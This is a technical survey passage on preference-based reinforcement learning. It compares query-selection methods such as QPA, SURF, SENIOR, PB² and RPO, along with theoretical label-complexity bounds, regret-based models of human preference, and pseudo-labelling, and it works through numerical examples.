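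More seriously, the bound only concerns how well the agent can value what it already does. To improve, the agent has to judge actions it rarely takes, and the learned reward for those actions may be badly wrong. SAC's policy is partly random, so the agent does try actions close to its usual ones. When Hu and colleagues removed the part of SAC that encourages this randomness, QPA did worse.

### Returns at fixed budgets

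Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a method that fills in some of the labels itself. All three had the same number of answers from a perfect scripted teacher. Each figure averages five runs, and the last column is SAC trained on the true reward:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
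| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer Open (success) | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open (success) | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On Walker, QPA earned more reward with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. That is 60% fewer labels, but at four seconds per answer it saves a person only six minutes. More time could be saved on the harder tasks, but the evidence there is weaker. On Quadruped, both methods had a standard deviation of about 300, which is larger than the gap between them, and the two robot-arm results are too close to tell apart. On Humanoid, halving the labels left all three methods close to failure.

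These returns also reflect a third part of QPA, which cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets and gives them all the original label. When Hu and colleagues added the parts to PEBBLE one by one, questions about recent behaviour helped, and combining them with recent training data proved essential. The snippets helped on most tasks, but not all.

The researchers also gave 100 answers themselves on Cheetah, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The researchers could skip hard pairs, which didn't count towards the 100. Their answers produced a more natural run than the scripted teacher's did. The scripted teacher rewarded only forward speed, so it preferred a robot sliding on its back to one standing still.

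### Mixing in older questions

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of asking about older behaviour by drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the walking and running tasks fell. They argue that an older clip shows high-reward behaviour only by chance, so most of these questions use a label on behaviour the agent no longer shows.

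The test covered only older clips that the program picked at random, and a rule that chose them carefully might do better. The replay buffer is also a poor source of new behaviour, since it only holds what the agent has already done.

The pool can also be too narrow. Hu and colleagues tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories and generally favoured 10. With 50, QPA lost its advantage on Quadruped running. With 5, the results weren't always better than with 10, possibly because the clips were so alike that comparing them gave little information.

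### Accurate where the agent goes

Suppose the current policy visits 5% of the possible states. One reward model has an average error of 0.01 in those states and 1.0 everywhere else. Another has an error of 0.3 everywhere. Averaged over all states, the first model's error is 0.95, about three times the second's. In the states the policy visits, the first model's error is one-thirtieth of the second's. The first model is better for training this policy, but someone choosing by average error over all states would reject it.

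The Reacher model described earlier had the opposite problem: it did well on held-out preferences but failed on the states its policy visited. A more useful check would use new clips from the current policy, and someone would have to repeat it as the policy changed. These checks need extra labels, which a method limited to 60 can hardly spare.

### Using the reward again

A new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward passes through states that the trained policy no longer visits. McKinney and colleagues show how this retraining can fail in a small world with two rooms and a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Trained agents stay inside, so few comparisons show the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any in the inner room. Some new policies trained on such a network did much better than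 the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a return close to zero.

Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in that world, because their spurious high rewards rarely coincided. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original, whose performance had hardly changed. QPA uses one network to save computing, so it lacks this protection, and it also concentrates its labels on a smaller area. Hu and colleagues don't report training new policies on QPA's rewards. The outcome is hard to guess, because QPA collects labels throughout learning, so they do include the agent's early mistakes.

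Reuse sometimes works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, and the policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose policy got worse when they trained it for many more steps than they had used during the repair, and they recommend using the same number of steps for both. The glucose result suggests that a reward can be good enough to train a new policy and still not be safe to optimise indefinitely.

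### When the policy moves on

Even the original policy drifts away from the behaviour its labels cover. On Walker, QPA trains for 20,000 steps between rounds of questions, long enough for the agent to find behaviour the reward model overrates. The next round draws on recent clips, so the teacher will probably see the new behaviour and can rank it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw this kind of recovery on Atari, where scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

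QPA's agents stopped improving on some of the harder tasks once the labels ran out. With more labels, spread throughout training, they often learned faster than SAC with the true reward, and on Quadruped running they reached a higher final return. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward captures some of the long-term consequences of an action, as Christiano and colleagues had suggested about their own results. Using all the labels early may therefore lose some of QPA's benefit.

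A few labels on unfamiliar behavior can also be misleading. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, for many methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences, one comparison involving a poor option can be enough to make that option look best, even when the data cover the good options well. This happens when the poor option wins its only comparison by luck and no other comparison contradicts the result. In live training, the agent would try the option, and a later comparison could correct the mistake if any labels were left.

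Learning behaviour that the agent has never tried is harder. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with a target policy if the stored data cover what that policy does. QPA's questions cover what the current policy does, so the agent has to reach better behaviour through a series of small improvements, with fresh labels along the way. It can get stuck if it has to do worse before it can do better.

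### SENIOR

Two recent clips may also make a poor comparison. *STAIR* (2025) describes this problem in tasks with stages, such as reaching for a handle and then pulling it. If people always prefer the pulling, comparing a clip of one stage with a clip of the other gives no information about how to reach or how to pull. In a test where the teacher had this bias, agents learned faster from pairs taken from the same stage. QPA chooses randomly among recent clips, so it can still pair clips from different stages.

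Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, instead try to avoid clips in which little happens. A reward model's predictions can be very uncertain for clips of a robot arm that is barely moving, but a person will struggle to say which of two such clips is better. SENIOR scores candidate pairs by how much the gripper moves, keeps the top 30%, and from these picks the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. The direction measure is crude because it finds the line along which the gripper mostly moved but not which way it was going.

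SENIOR also changes where the agent explores. It adds a bonus to the learned reward based on the ratio

$$g(p)=\frac{\hat f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{\hat f_{\text{visited}}(p)}$$

where p is a gripper position. The numerator estimates how common positions near p are in the preference data, and the denominator how common they are in the agent's experience. If the first is 10% and the second 2%, the ratio is 5, and if the two are reversed, it is 0.2. The program rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1 and gives it less weight as training goes on. In a task with a door lock, the agent came to spend its time around the lock. An agent that explored wherever its reward model was uncertain did not.

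Ni and colleagues tested six robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher, allowing 250 labels on four of them and 1,000 on the other two. PEBBLE succeeded 53% of the time on average, and 86% with SENIOR added. The average was 97% when SENIOR was added to Meta-Reward-Net, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value network predicts the preferences. Each of SENIOR's two parts improved Meta-Reward-Net on its own, and using both worked best.

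QPA also averaged 53%, no better than PEBBLE, though it did much better on Handle Press (80% against 42%) and much worse on Window Close (26% against 60%). The average result conflicts with the claim that QPA is better across a wide range of tasks, but less than it first appears to, because Hu and colleagues found only a small lead on robot-arm tasks and used 2,000 or 3,000 labels.

SENIOR is harder to reconcile with the idea that questions must concern recent behaviour. It chooses clips from the replay buffer without favouring recent ones, and it still did much better than QPA. Hu and colleagues showed that randomly chosen questions about older behaviour waste labels, but SENIOR's results suggest that such questions can be useful if they are chosen well. SENIOR selects pairs that are meant to be easier for people to judge, but this benefit remains untested because the teacher was scripted.

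### Three agents instead of one

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, keep QPA's recent questions but draw them from three agents. All three share one reward model. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward, much as QPA's agent does. Each of the others also gets a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network looks at a state s and estimates the probability q(i | s) that agent i produced it, and agent i trains on

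$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(i\mid s)$$

If the network assigns equal probability to the three agents, q is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. If it assigns 80% to the right agent, the logarithm is −0.22, so an agent gets a larger bonus by going where the others don't. An agent only gets this bonus while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops it from being different but useless. After each round of questions, the other agents start again from a copy of the anchor. The program also switches off the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps, so that they can adapt to the updated reward.

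In a maze, PB²'s extra agents helped it recover from an error that QPA did not correct. After the same four labels, both methods had learned to favour the upper-left region, which was the wrong place. QPA's agent was still there after 20 labels, because its questions had kept refining the reward in that region. One of PB²'s three agents had found a better route by the twelfth label. Comparisons between that route and the other agents' behaviour corrected the shared reward model, and by the sixteenth label all three agents were following the better route.

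Over five runs on this maze, PB² earned an average return of 146 with 20 labels, compared with 111 for QPA. With eight labels, it did worse than every other method tested (19 against 31 for QPA). Driss and colleagues also tried a version of the square, where PB² was ahead at four, six and eight labels and slightly behind QPA at ten.

The same results raise a doubt about Hu and colleagues' first experiment. In this version of the square, PEBBLE did better than QPA with four, six and eight labels, and worse only with ten. This isn't an exact repeat, because the clips were longer, and the results varied a lot between runs. But they suggest that the benefit of recent questions in such a small world depends on the details of the setup.

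On the walking and running tasks, PB² and QPA performed about equally with a perfect teacher. Driss and colleagues then had the teacher answer at random whenever two clips' totals differed by less than 10% of the larger one, as with 30 and 28. On Walker, PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. A single agent's recent clips are often similar, and this teacher makes mistakes only when comparing similar clips. People may also make many of their mistakes on similar clips, but nobody has yet tested PB² with people.

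PB² therefore supports QPA's emphasis on current behaviour but shows that one agent's current behaviour can be too narrow. Hu and colleagues had already argued that the agent should do the exploring and the questions should follow the agent. In the maze, QPA's single agent didn't explore enough for that to work.

Driss and colleagues also tested a simpler way to get varied behaviour, giving each of the three agents its own reward network from an ensemble. The networks soon became so similar that the agents behaved alike, and the system performed much like QPA. This may help explain why choosing questions by disagreement has a mixed record, since networks that have learned nearly the same reward will seldom disagree, even where they are wrong.

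## How many comparisons the theory requires

The selection rules so far came mostly from intuition and were tested in experiments on a few simulated robots. Theorists instead assume that the reward and people's answers have a simple form, then prove how many comparisons are enough to find a good policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do this for an algorithm that is also fast enough to run, unlike many earlier algorithms with guarantees.

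They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as a robot's speed and how upright it is. The program knows the features but not the weights, θ. A person compares two whole trajectories. The program adds up each feature over each trajectory, with later steps counting for less, and writes z for the difference between the two lists of totals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person prefers the first trajectory with probability

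$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot z),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Learning the reward therefore means estimating d numbers by logistic regression, a convex problem that computers solve quickly.

### What one comparison is worth

Let y be 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. On average the slope is zero, and its covariance is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Statisticians call this covariance the Fisher information. It measures how sharply an answer distinguishes one set of weights from a slightly different set. Information from separate comparisons adds up:

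$$I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top}$$

With enough labels, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

Suppose there are two features, speed and posture. Each pair of trajectories differs by one unit in one of them, and p is always near 0.5, so each comparison adds about 0.25 to the information about the feature it tests. One hundred pairs that differ in speed give 25 for speed and 0 for posture. The standard error of the speed weight is then 1/√25, or 0.2, but the posture weight can't be estimated. Splitting the 100 pairs evenly between the features gives 12.5 for each, and a standard error of about 0.28 on each weight. Halving that error to 0.14 requires information of 50 for each weight, which takes 400 comparisons, four times as many.

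A comparison can also test both features at once. Suppose 50 pairs compare a fast, upright robot with a slow, stooped one, and another 50 compare a fast, stooped robot with a slow, upright one. The robots in each pair differ by one unit in each feature. The information is then 25 for each weight, so both standard errors fall to 0.2 with the same 100 labels.

For a given z, a comparison provides less information as p moves away from 0.5. At p = 0.95, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value at 0.5, so it takes about five such labels to match one at 0.5. But the information also depends on z. Two identical trajectories have p = 0.5 and z = 0, and comparing them provides no information. With a single feature whose weight is 1, a difference of 0.1 gives information of 0.0025 and a difference of 1 gives 0.20. Information peaks at 0.44, when the difference is about 2.4 and p is 0.92. Selecting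 pairs only because p is near 0.5 can therefore produce comparisons between trajectories that hardly differ, which provide little information.

### Exploring with random weights

The basic algorithm is called Randomized Preference Optimization, or RPO. In each round, the program fits weights θ̂ to all the answers so far. It then draws random weights from a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with covariance β²V⁻¹, where

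$$V=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant and β sets how widely the draws vary. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy for the random weights. The program runs this policy and the previous round's policy, asks a person which trajectory is better, and adds the answer to its data.

V is the information matrix without the factor p(1 − p). If 100 comparisons have tested only speed and λ is 1, V is 101 for speed and 1 for posture, so the random posture weight varies about ten times as widely as the random speed weight. In some rounds, the agent trains as if standing upright were very valuable, and in others as if it were bad. Comparing the resulting policies provides the missing information about posture.

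Many earlier algorithms searched for the policies whose comparison would be most informative. The random draws avoid this search, which is computationally intractable even in a small environment with fully known rules.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of RPO over T rounds is at most

$$R(T)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T\,\log^3(dT/\delta)}\right)$$

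Each round's regret is the best possible true return minus the average true return of the two policies. Total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

A small average doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, so another version of RPO centres the random weights on zero. This makes the agent explore without optimising for good performance, and it can perform badly throughout training. At the end, the program averages its weight estimates and trains a policy on the average. That policy comes within ε of the best possible return after roughly κd³/ε² comparisons. Whether one algorithm can provide both guarantees is an open question.

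Under this bound, halving ε requires four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features requires eight times as many. The factor κ is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the preference probability in the most one-sided comparison the assumptions allow. It is 21 if p is 0.95, but about 22,000 if the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10. With ten features, κ = 21 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.1 million comparisons before constants and logarithms. Because the bound covers the worst case, it is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for deciding how many labels to collect.

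### Choosing a batch of questions

RPO needs an answer in every round, so a person would have to wait while each policy trained. A revised algorithm, LRPO-OD, collects pairs of trajectories and asks for no comparisons until the collected pairs would increase the determinant of V by a set factor. The determinant summarizes in one number how tightly the comparisons constrain all the weights together. In the two-feature example, the matrix with 25 and 0 has a determinant of 0, while the even split has a determinant of 12.5 × 12.5, or about 156.

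The program then decides which of the collected pairs to ask about, using a method from statistics called D-optimal design, which looks for the set of questions with the largest determinant. Finding the best set is a hard combinatorial problem, so the program adds one pair at a time. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by

$$1+z^{\top}V^{-1}z$$

If V is 10 for speed and 2 for posture, a pair that differs by one unit in speed multiplies the determinant by 1.1, and a pair that differs by one unit in posture multiplies it by 1.5. The program picks the posture pair, updates V and repeats. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if people had compared every collected pair. A standard result guarantees that this step-by-step method brings the determinant's logarithm to at least 63% of its best possible value.

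The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. But the choice of pairs doesn't account for p(1 − p), so a pair with a large z can look informative even if everyone would answer it the same way.

The design also isn't guaranteed to save labels. An earlier proof showed that, in the worst case, any method that keeps regret to about √T needs a number of comparisons proportional to T. The design saves labels only when the collected pairs are partly redundant.

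### Balancing a pole with 150 answers

The experiments used one simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart that moves left and right. A scripted teacher judged each pair of trajectories by the task's true reward. RPO used five comparisons in each of 30 rounds, or 150 in total, and its policies performed about as well as policies trained on 4,915,200 values of the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best of the three versions tested and needed significantly fewer comparisons than RPO.

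The figure of 4.9 million overstates the saving, because RPO's agent also needs a reward at every step but computes it from the estimated weights. Other preference-based methods are a better baseline. On other versions of the pole task, Akrour's team needed two answers on average and Lee and colleagues used 50, which suggests that 150 is not unusually low.

The runs also don't test the proofs very closely. They used a simple formula for β instead of the value the proof requires, and their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. The results do show that the worst-case count is far too pessimistic for an easy task with known features.

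### Exploring first and asking later

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) presents REGIME, an algorithm that collects all its trajectories before people compare any of them. REGIME first explores to learn how the environment responds to actions. It then finds pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in the directions that earlier pairs have covered least, and runs each pair to produce trajectories. People compare these trajectories in a single session, and the algorithm fits the reward weights to their answers and computes a policy.

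The number of labels REGIME requires grows with κ²d²/ε² and doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. Ignoring other factors, this is smaller than Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound only when κ is less than d. Those factors matter, though, since doubling the length of the trajectories multiplies REGIME's bound by 32. REGIME's search for informative policies is also one of the intractable computations that RPO avoids.

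REGIME collects trajectories that cover every feature, and it assumes that each feature has the same weight everywhere. Once those weights are known, the reward is also known in situations that no comparison showed, so there is much less reason to ask people about the agent's current behaviour. REGIME therefore need not contradict the 2017 Pong result, where collecting every label at the start failed.

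Zhan and colleagues present PEBBLE as a practical example of their framework, but it fits only partly, because it keeps collecting comparisons as the policy improves.

The analysis also covers comparisons of actions instead of trajectories. For trajectories, κ grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward, whereas for actions the number of comparisons required depends on the advantage, which is how much return an action gains or loses relative to following the best policy. The advantage can be much smaller than a whole trajectory's reward, but the person has to be able to judge it.

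### Easy problems and hard ones

Worst-case bounds are the same for all problems of the same size. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) derive a bound that depends on the particular problem. They start with a fixed pool of pairs, such as two chatbot answers to each of many prompts, and try to predict the preferred option in every pair.

Some uncertainty doesn't matter for that purpose. If the program estimates that one answer is better by 3, give or take 2, the whole range favors that answer. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 1, either answer could be better, even though the range is narrower. Methods based only on the width of the range would select the first pair for comparison. Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that subtracts the estimated gap from the margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result. It would select the second pair,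 which scores 0.8, over the first, which scores −1.

In a simple case, each of d pairs tests a different feature, and all the weights are 1 except for one small weight, ε. A rule based on width spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs and needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

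In general, the difficulty of a problem depends on

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_z\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta\cdot z)^2}$$

Here λ is the share of questions given to each pair, and H(λ) is the resulting average information per question, including the p(1 − p) factor. The numerator measures the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The best allocation minimizes the largest of these ratios. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that reliably gets every pair right. If no pair is more one-sided than 95 to 5, ρ* is at most about 2.6 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, so little room remains for a better allocation.

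Other terms in the guarantee are much larger. With ten features, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than 10 million labels. The algorithm with the guarantee also has to collect new answers to all its main questions at the end, because its confidence bound holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that reused earlier answers and needed 75 warm-up labels for 15 features.

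In a simulated test, 40 of the 100 pairs had very small reward gaps and differed in only a few ways. The practical version settled more pairs than five alternatives did, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 0.5 did much worse, because it kept selecting those 40 pairs, which gave little information about the other features.

An agent that needs a good policy may not need to get every pair right. In the example with 100 features, about half of the 200 labels go to the one feature that matters least. Getting that feature's sign wrong would usually reduce the agent's return only a little.

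### Networks and changing raters

All these bounds depend on the number of features in a fixed list, but a neural reward model learns its features as it fits the labels, so the information in a comparison changes during training. The matrix would also have 10 billion entries for a network of 100,000 weights. In their tests on chatbot answers, Zhao and Jun avoided the problem by freezing a language model and fitting only a final layer of weights. Metcalf and colleagues' linear layer would also be closer to the theory than a fully trained network. But if no weighted sum of the frozen features matches what people want, the learned reward will be wrong however many labels are added.

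The theory also assumes that a single set of weights produces every answer. Suppose two people each answer half the questions, and one gives speed a weight of 2 and the other −2. On pairs that differ by one unit of speed, the first person prefers the faster robot 88% of the time and the second 12%. The pooled answers split evenly, so the estimated weight is about 0, although neither person is indifferent to speed. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error from 0.2 after 100 labels to 0.02 after 10,000, but the estimate stays near 0. Much the same happens if one person's standards change halfway through.

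### Judging a clip by where it leads

Even one consistent person may not judge a segment by adding up the rewards in it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

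They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much its actions cost compared with the best possible ones. This applies the idea of regret to a clip instead of a learning algorithm. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s. The probability of preferring A is then σ(regret of B − regret of A).

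Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips start five steps away. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

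Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to policies that matched people's interests better. This fits the 2017 result on Enduro, where people favoured progress towards passing a car. But the regret model assumes that people recognise good actions, so a grid world, where people can easily see the best route, is a favourable test. The assumption is less plausible for a robot with dozens of joints.

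Some problems remain even with unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They identify three situations in which preferences based on summed reward offer no such guarantee: when answers contain no randomness, when segments are a single step long, and when trajectories can have different lengths. In the robot example, where trajectories can differ in length, adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But it turns −1 per step into +1, so the robot now does best by never reaching the goal.

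### More labels for the wrong reward

The car example shows how a wrong model of preferences can produce a wrong reward. Suppose the true weight on scraping the wall is −1, and people choose the car that escapes with a scrape 90% of the time. If scraping is the only feature that differs between the two clips, a program that assumes people compare summed reward will estimate its weight as log(0.9/0.1), or +2.2. The standard error is 0.33 with 100 labels and 0.033 with 10,000, so more labels make the estimate more precise but leave its sign wrong. Comparisons between scraping and clean driving would pull the weight down, but no single weight could fit both sets of answers.

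*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines more generally what happens when people judge by regret but a program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns the optimal advantage of each action and treats it as a reward. In the goal example, it would learn 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, although the true reward is −1 for both. An agent trained on these values still goes to the goal, so the mistake can be harmless in the original task. But if the goal moves, the learned reward sends the agent to the old location, while the true reward would send it to the new one.

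The regret model takes more computation to fit than the summed-reward model because the program has to re-estimate the best policy's values whenever the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* acknowledges that regret fits human answers better but describes summed reward as appealing because it is simpler to fit.

*SP3O* takes a position between the two. It assumes that people add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect afterwards if the agent carries on with its present policy:

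$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\big[R_A+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q_A\big]-\big[R_B+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q_B\big]\Big)$$

R is the discounted reward before the last of the clip's L steps, and Q̂ is the person's estimate of the reward from that step onwards. The person has to predict what this agent will do, but doesn't need to know the best policy. If a robot runs well towards a goal but always trips just before reaching it, the regret model gives the run full credit, while this model takes the coming fall into account.

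The method trains the policy without a reward model. It collects many answers about the same pair of clips and uses the share favouring each clip to estimate the difference in their returns. If 37 of 50 answers favour clip A, the estimated difference is log(37/13), or 1.05. The method then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, by an amount that depends on this estimate.

On three simulated robots, at least one version of SP3O beat three other methods without reward models when episodes were longest. The scripted teacher followed the assumed formula, using the rewards that actually came after each segment, so the result doesn't show that people judge this way. In a separate HalfCheetah test, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the teacher could watch, as the paper's analysis of segment length predicts.

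With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, each policy update used 900 pairs, and the teacher answered each pair 50 times. Over 100 updates, that comes to 4.5 million answers, or 5,000 hours of work at four seconds each. The paper acknowledges that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggests that a rule-based program or an AI model could give the answers instead.

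## Letting models supply some of the labels

SP3O's 4.5 million answers are an extreme case, but a program could also supply some of the answers in a much smaller budget. By the time a person has compared a hundred pairs of segments, the agent's replay buffer holds many thousands of pairs that nobody has looked at. A pseudo-label is a model's answer for such a pair, which training treats as if a person had given it. The reward model can supply these answers itself, based on what it has learned from the person so far, or an outside model can supply them based on other data, such as captioned pictures.

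### A reward model that labels its own pairs

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. At each training step, the program draws a batch of pairs that the teacher has labelled and a batch four times as large that nobody has labelled. For each unlabelled pair, the reward model predicts which segment the teacher would prefer, and this prediction becomes the pseudo-label ŷ. The reward model then trains on

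$$\text{loss}=L(A,B,y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[p>\tau]\,L(A',B',\hat y)$$

averaged over the two batches. Here L is the usual cross-entropy loss, A and B are a labelled pair with the teacher's answer y, and A′ and B′ are an unlabelled pair. The reward model gives its own answer ŷ a probability of p. The term in brackets is 1 if p is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the program ignores pairs on which the reward model is unsure. The weight λ sets how much pseudo-labels count. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

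Those thresholds are fairly easy to pass. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 requires the two segments' total predicted rewards to differ by log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. SURF's reward networks output a value between −1 and 1 for each step. Over 50 steps, an average difference of about 0.09 per step is therefore enough.

With only 100 labels, many reward models fit the teacher's answers equally well but make different predictions about the rest of the buffer. Training on pseudo-labels favours the models that also make confident predictions about the unlabelled pairs. The assumption that a good reward model will be confident about these pairs can be useful, but it comes from the method's designers, since the teacher hasn't judged them.

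### Cropping a labelled pair

SURF also gets more training examples from each answer through temporal cropping. For a labelled pair of 60-step segments, the program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each segment, and keeps the original label. It chooses the two starting points separately. The stretches are the same length because the Bradley-Terry formula adds up rewards, so a longer stretch could win just by having more steps. One labelled pair yields 1,441 different cropped pairs.

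Someone who prefers one clip of a walking robot would probably still prefer it if it began a few frames later, so the program crops unlabelled pairs as well as labelled ones. For an unlabelled pair, it takes the pseudo-label from the full segments and trains the reward model on the cropped ones, which pushes the model to predict the same preference for both versions.

Cropping can make a label false if it removes the step that determined the teacher's preference. Suppose a robot arm earns nothing in segment A until the last step, when it pulls a drawer open and earns a reward of 10. In segment B, the arm hovers near the handle and earns 0.1 in each of 60 steps, or 6 in total. The teacher prefers A. If the program crops both segments to 50 steps and cuts the last step of A, the totals become 0 for A and 5 for B, but A is still labelled as the better segment.

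This would happen often. If all lengths and starting points are equally likely, about 90% of crops leave out the last step of a 60-step segment, and half leave out the fifth step from the end. Only the middle 30 steps are always kept. The false label may help if A's earlier movements led to the drawer opening, because it then rewards the arm for those movements. But it may equally reward movements unrelated to the drawer.

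Shifting a clip matters less for walking, since a good stride looks good wherever the clip begins. But a small shift can still reverse the order of two nearly equal segments. *STRAPPER* (2023) describes a related problem, which it calls the similarity trap. Pairs of similar segments are hard to learn from, especially when many of the labels are pseudo-labels. Altered copies of a pair can also differ so much from the original data that training the model to treat them alike helps less.

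### What SURF saved

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks and three walking and running tasks. A perfect scripted teacher provided all the labels, and each result is an average of five runs. With 400 labels on Window Open, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. SURF also matched SAC on three other arm tasks. The label budgets for the six arm tasks went up to 10,000.

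PEBBLE had solved Window Open with 2,500 labels, so Park and colleagues report a roughly sixfold reduction. At four seconds per answer, that would cut a person's work from 2.8 hours to 27 minutes. But 2,500 was the smallest number tried in the original PEBBLE tests of that task, so PEBBLE might have needed fewer.

SURF also outperformed PEBBLE on the walking and running tasks with 100 or 1,000 labels. In Hu and colleagues' later comparison, however, it clearly beat PEBBLE only on Walker, which suggests that SURF's advantage depends on the task and the details of the set-up.

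Most tests of SURF's individual components used Walker with 100 labels. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone, and using both worked best. The same was true on two robot arm tasks, Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000. The benefit was largest with only 50 or 100 labels, when the teacher's answers left the most uncertainty about the reward.

Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.95 was worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold is higher here than in image recognition because a comparison has only two possible answers. Performance was more sensitive to λ, and they expect tuning it would improve performance further. Raising the ratio of unlabelled to labelled pairs from four to seven reduced performance slightly, perhaps because the reward model began to overfit to the labels it had generated.

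Cropping helped at every range tested. In the main experiments, the clip length varied by up to 5 steps either side of the middle value. Varying it by 20 worked slightly worse than varying it by 10. Multiplying the robot's recorded states by a random factor also helped, though less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made performance worse. These comparisons used Walker, where the reward is spread over the whole clip, so they provide little evidence about tasks in which one moment decides which clip is better.

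### How confident mistakes persist

With a budget of 100 labels, SURF collects ten human labels at a time and draws 100 unlabelled pairs for each one. After the first round, the reward model has ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Suppose that in most of the ten labelled pairs, the better walker also leaned forward. The reward model may learn to reward leaning, and give a leaning robot a 99.5% chance of beating an upright one that walks further. That prediction passes the confidence threshold, so the pair gets a pseudo-label favouring the leaning robot, and training on it makes the model more confident in the mistake.

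One correct answer from a person can undo the effect of a wrong pseudo-label. How strongly a label pushes the two totals apart depends on the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability the model gave that label. The wrong pseudo-label has a slope of 0.005, while a correct answer on the same pair has a slope of 0.995, about 200 times as large. The program also recomputes pseudo-labels at every training step, so it drops the wrong one as soon as the model's confidence falls below the threshold.

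A person can correct this mistake only if shown the pair. SURF selects pairs for human labeling where its ensemble of reward models disagrees, but three networks trained on the same ten human labels may all predict high reward for leaning, so a person is unlikely to see the pair. The confidence threshold can't filter out the mistake either, because the confidence is computed by the same model that made it.

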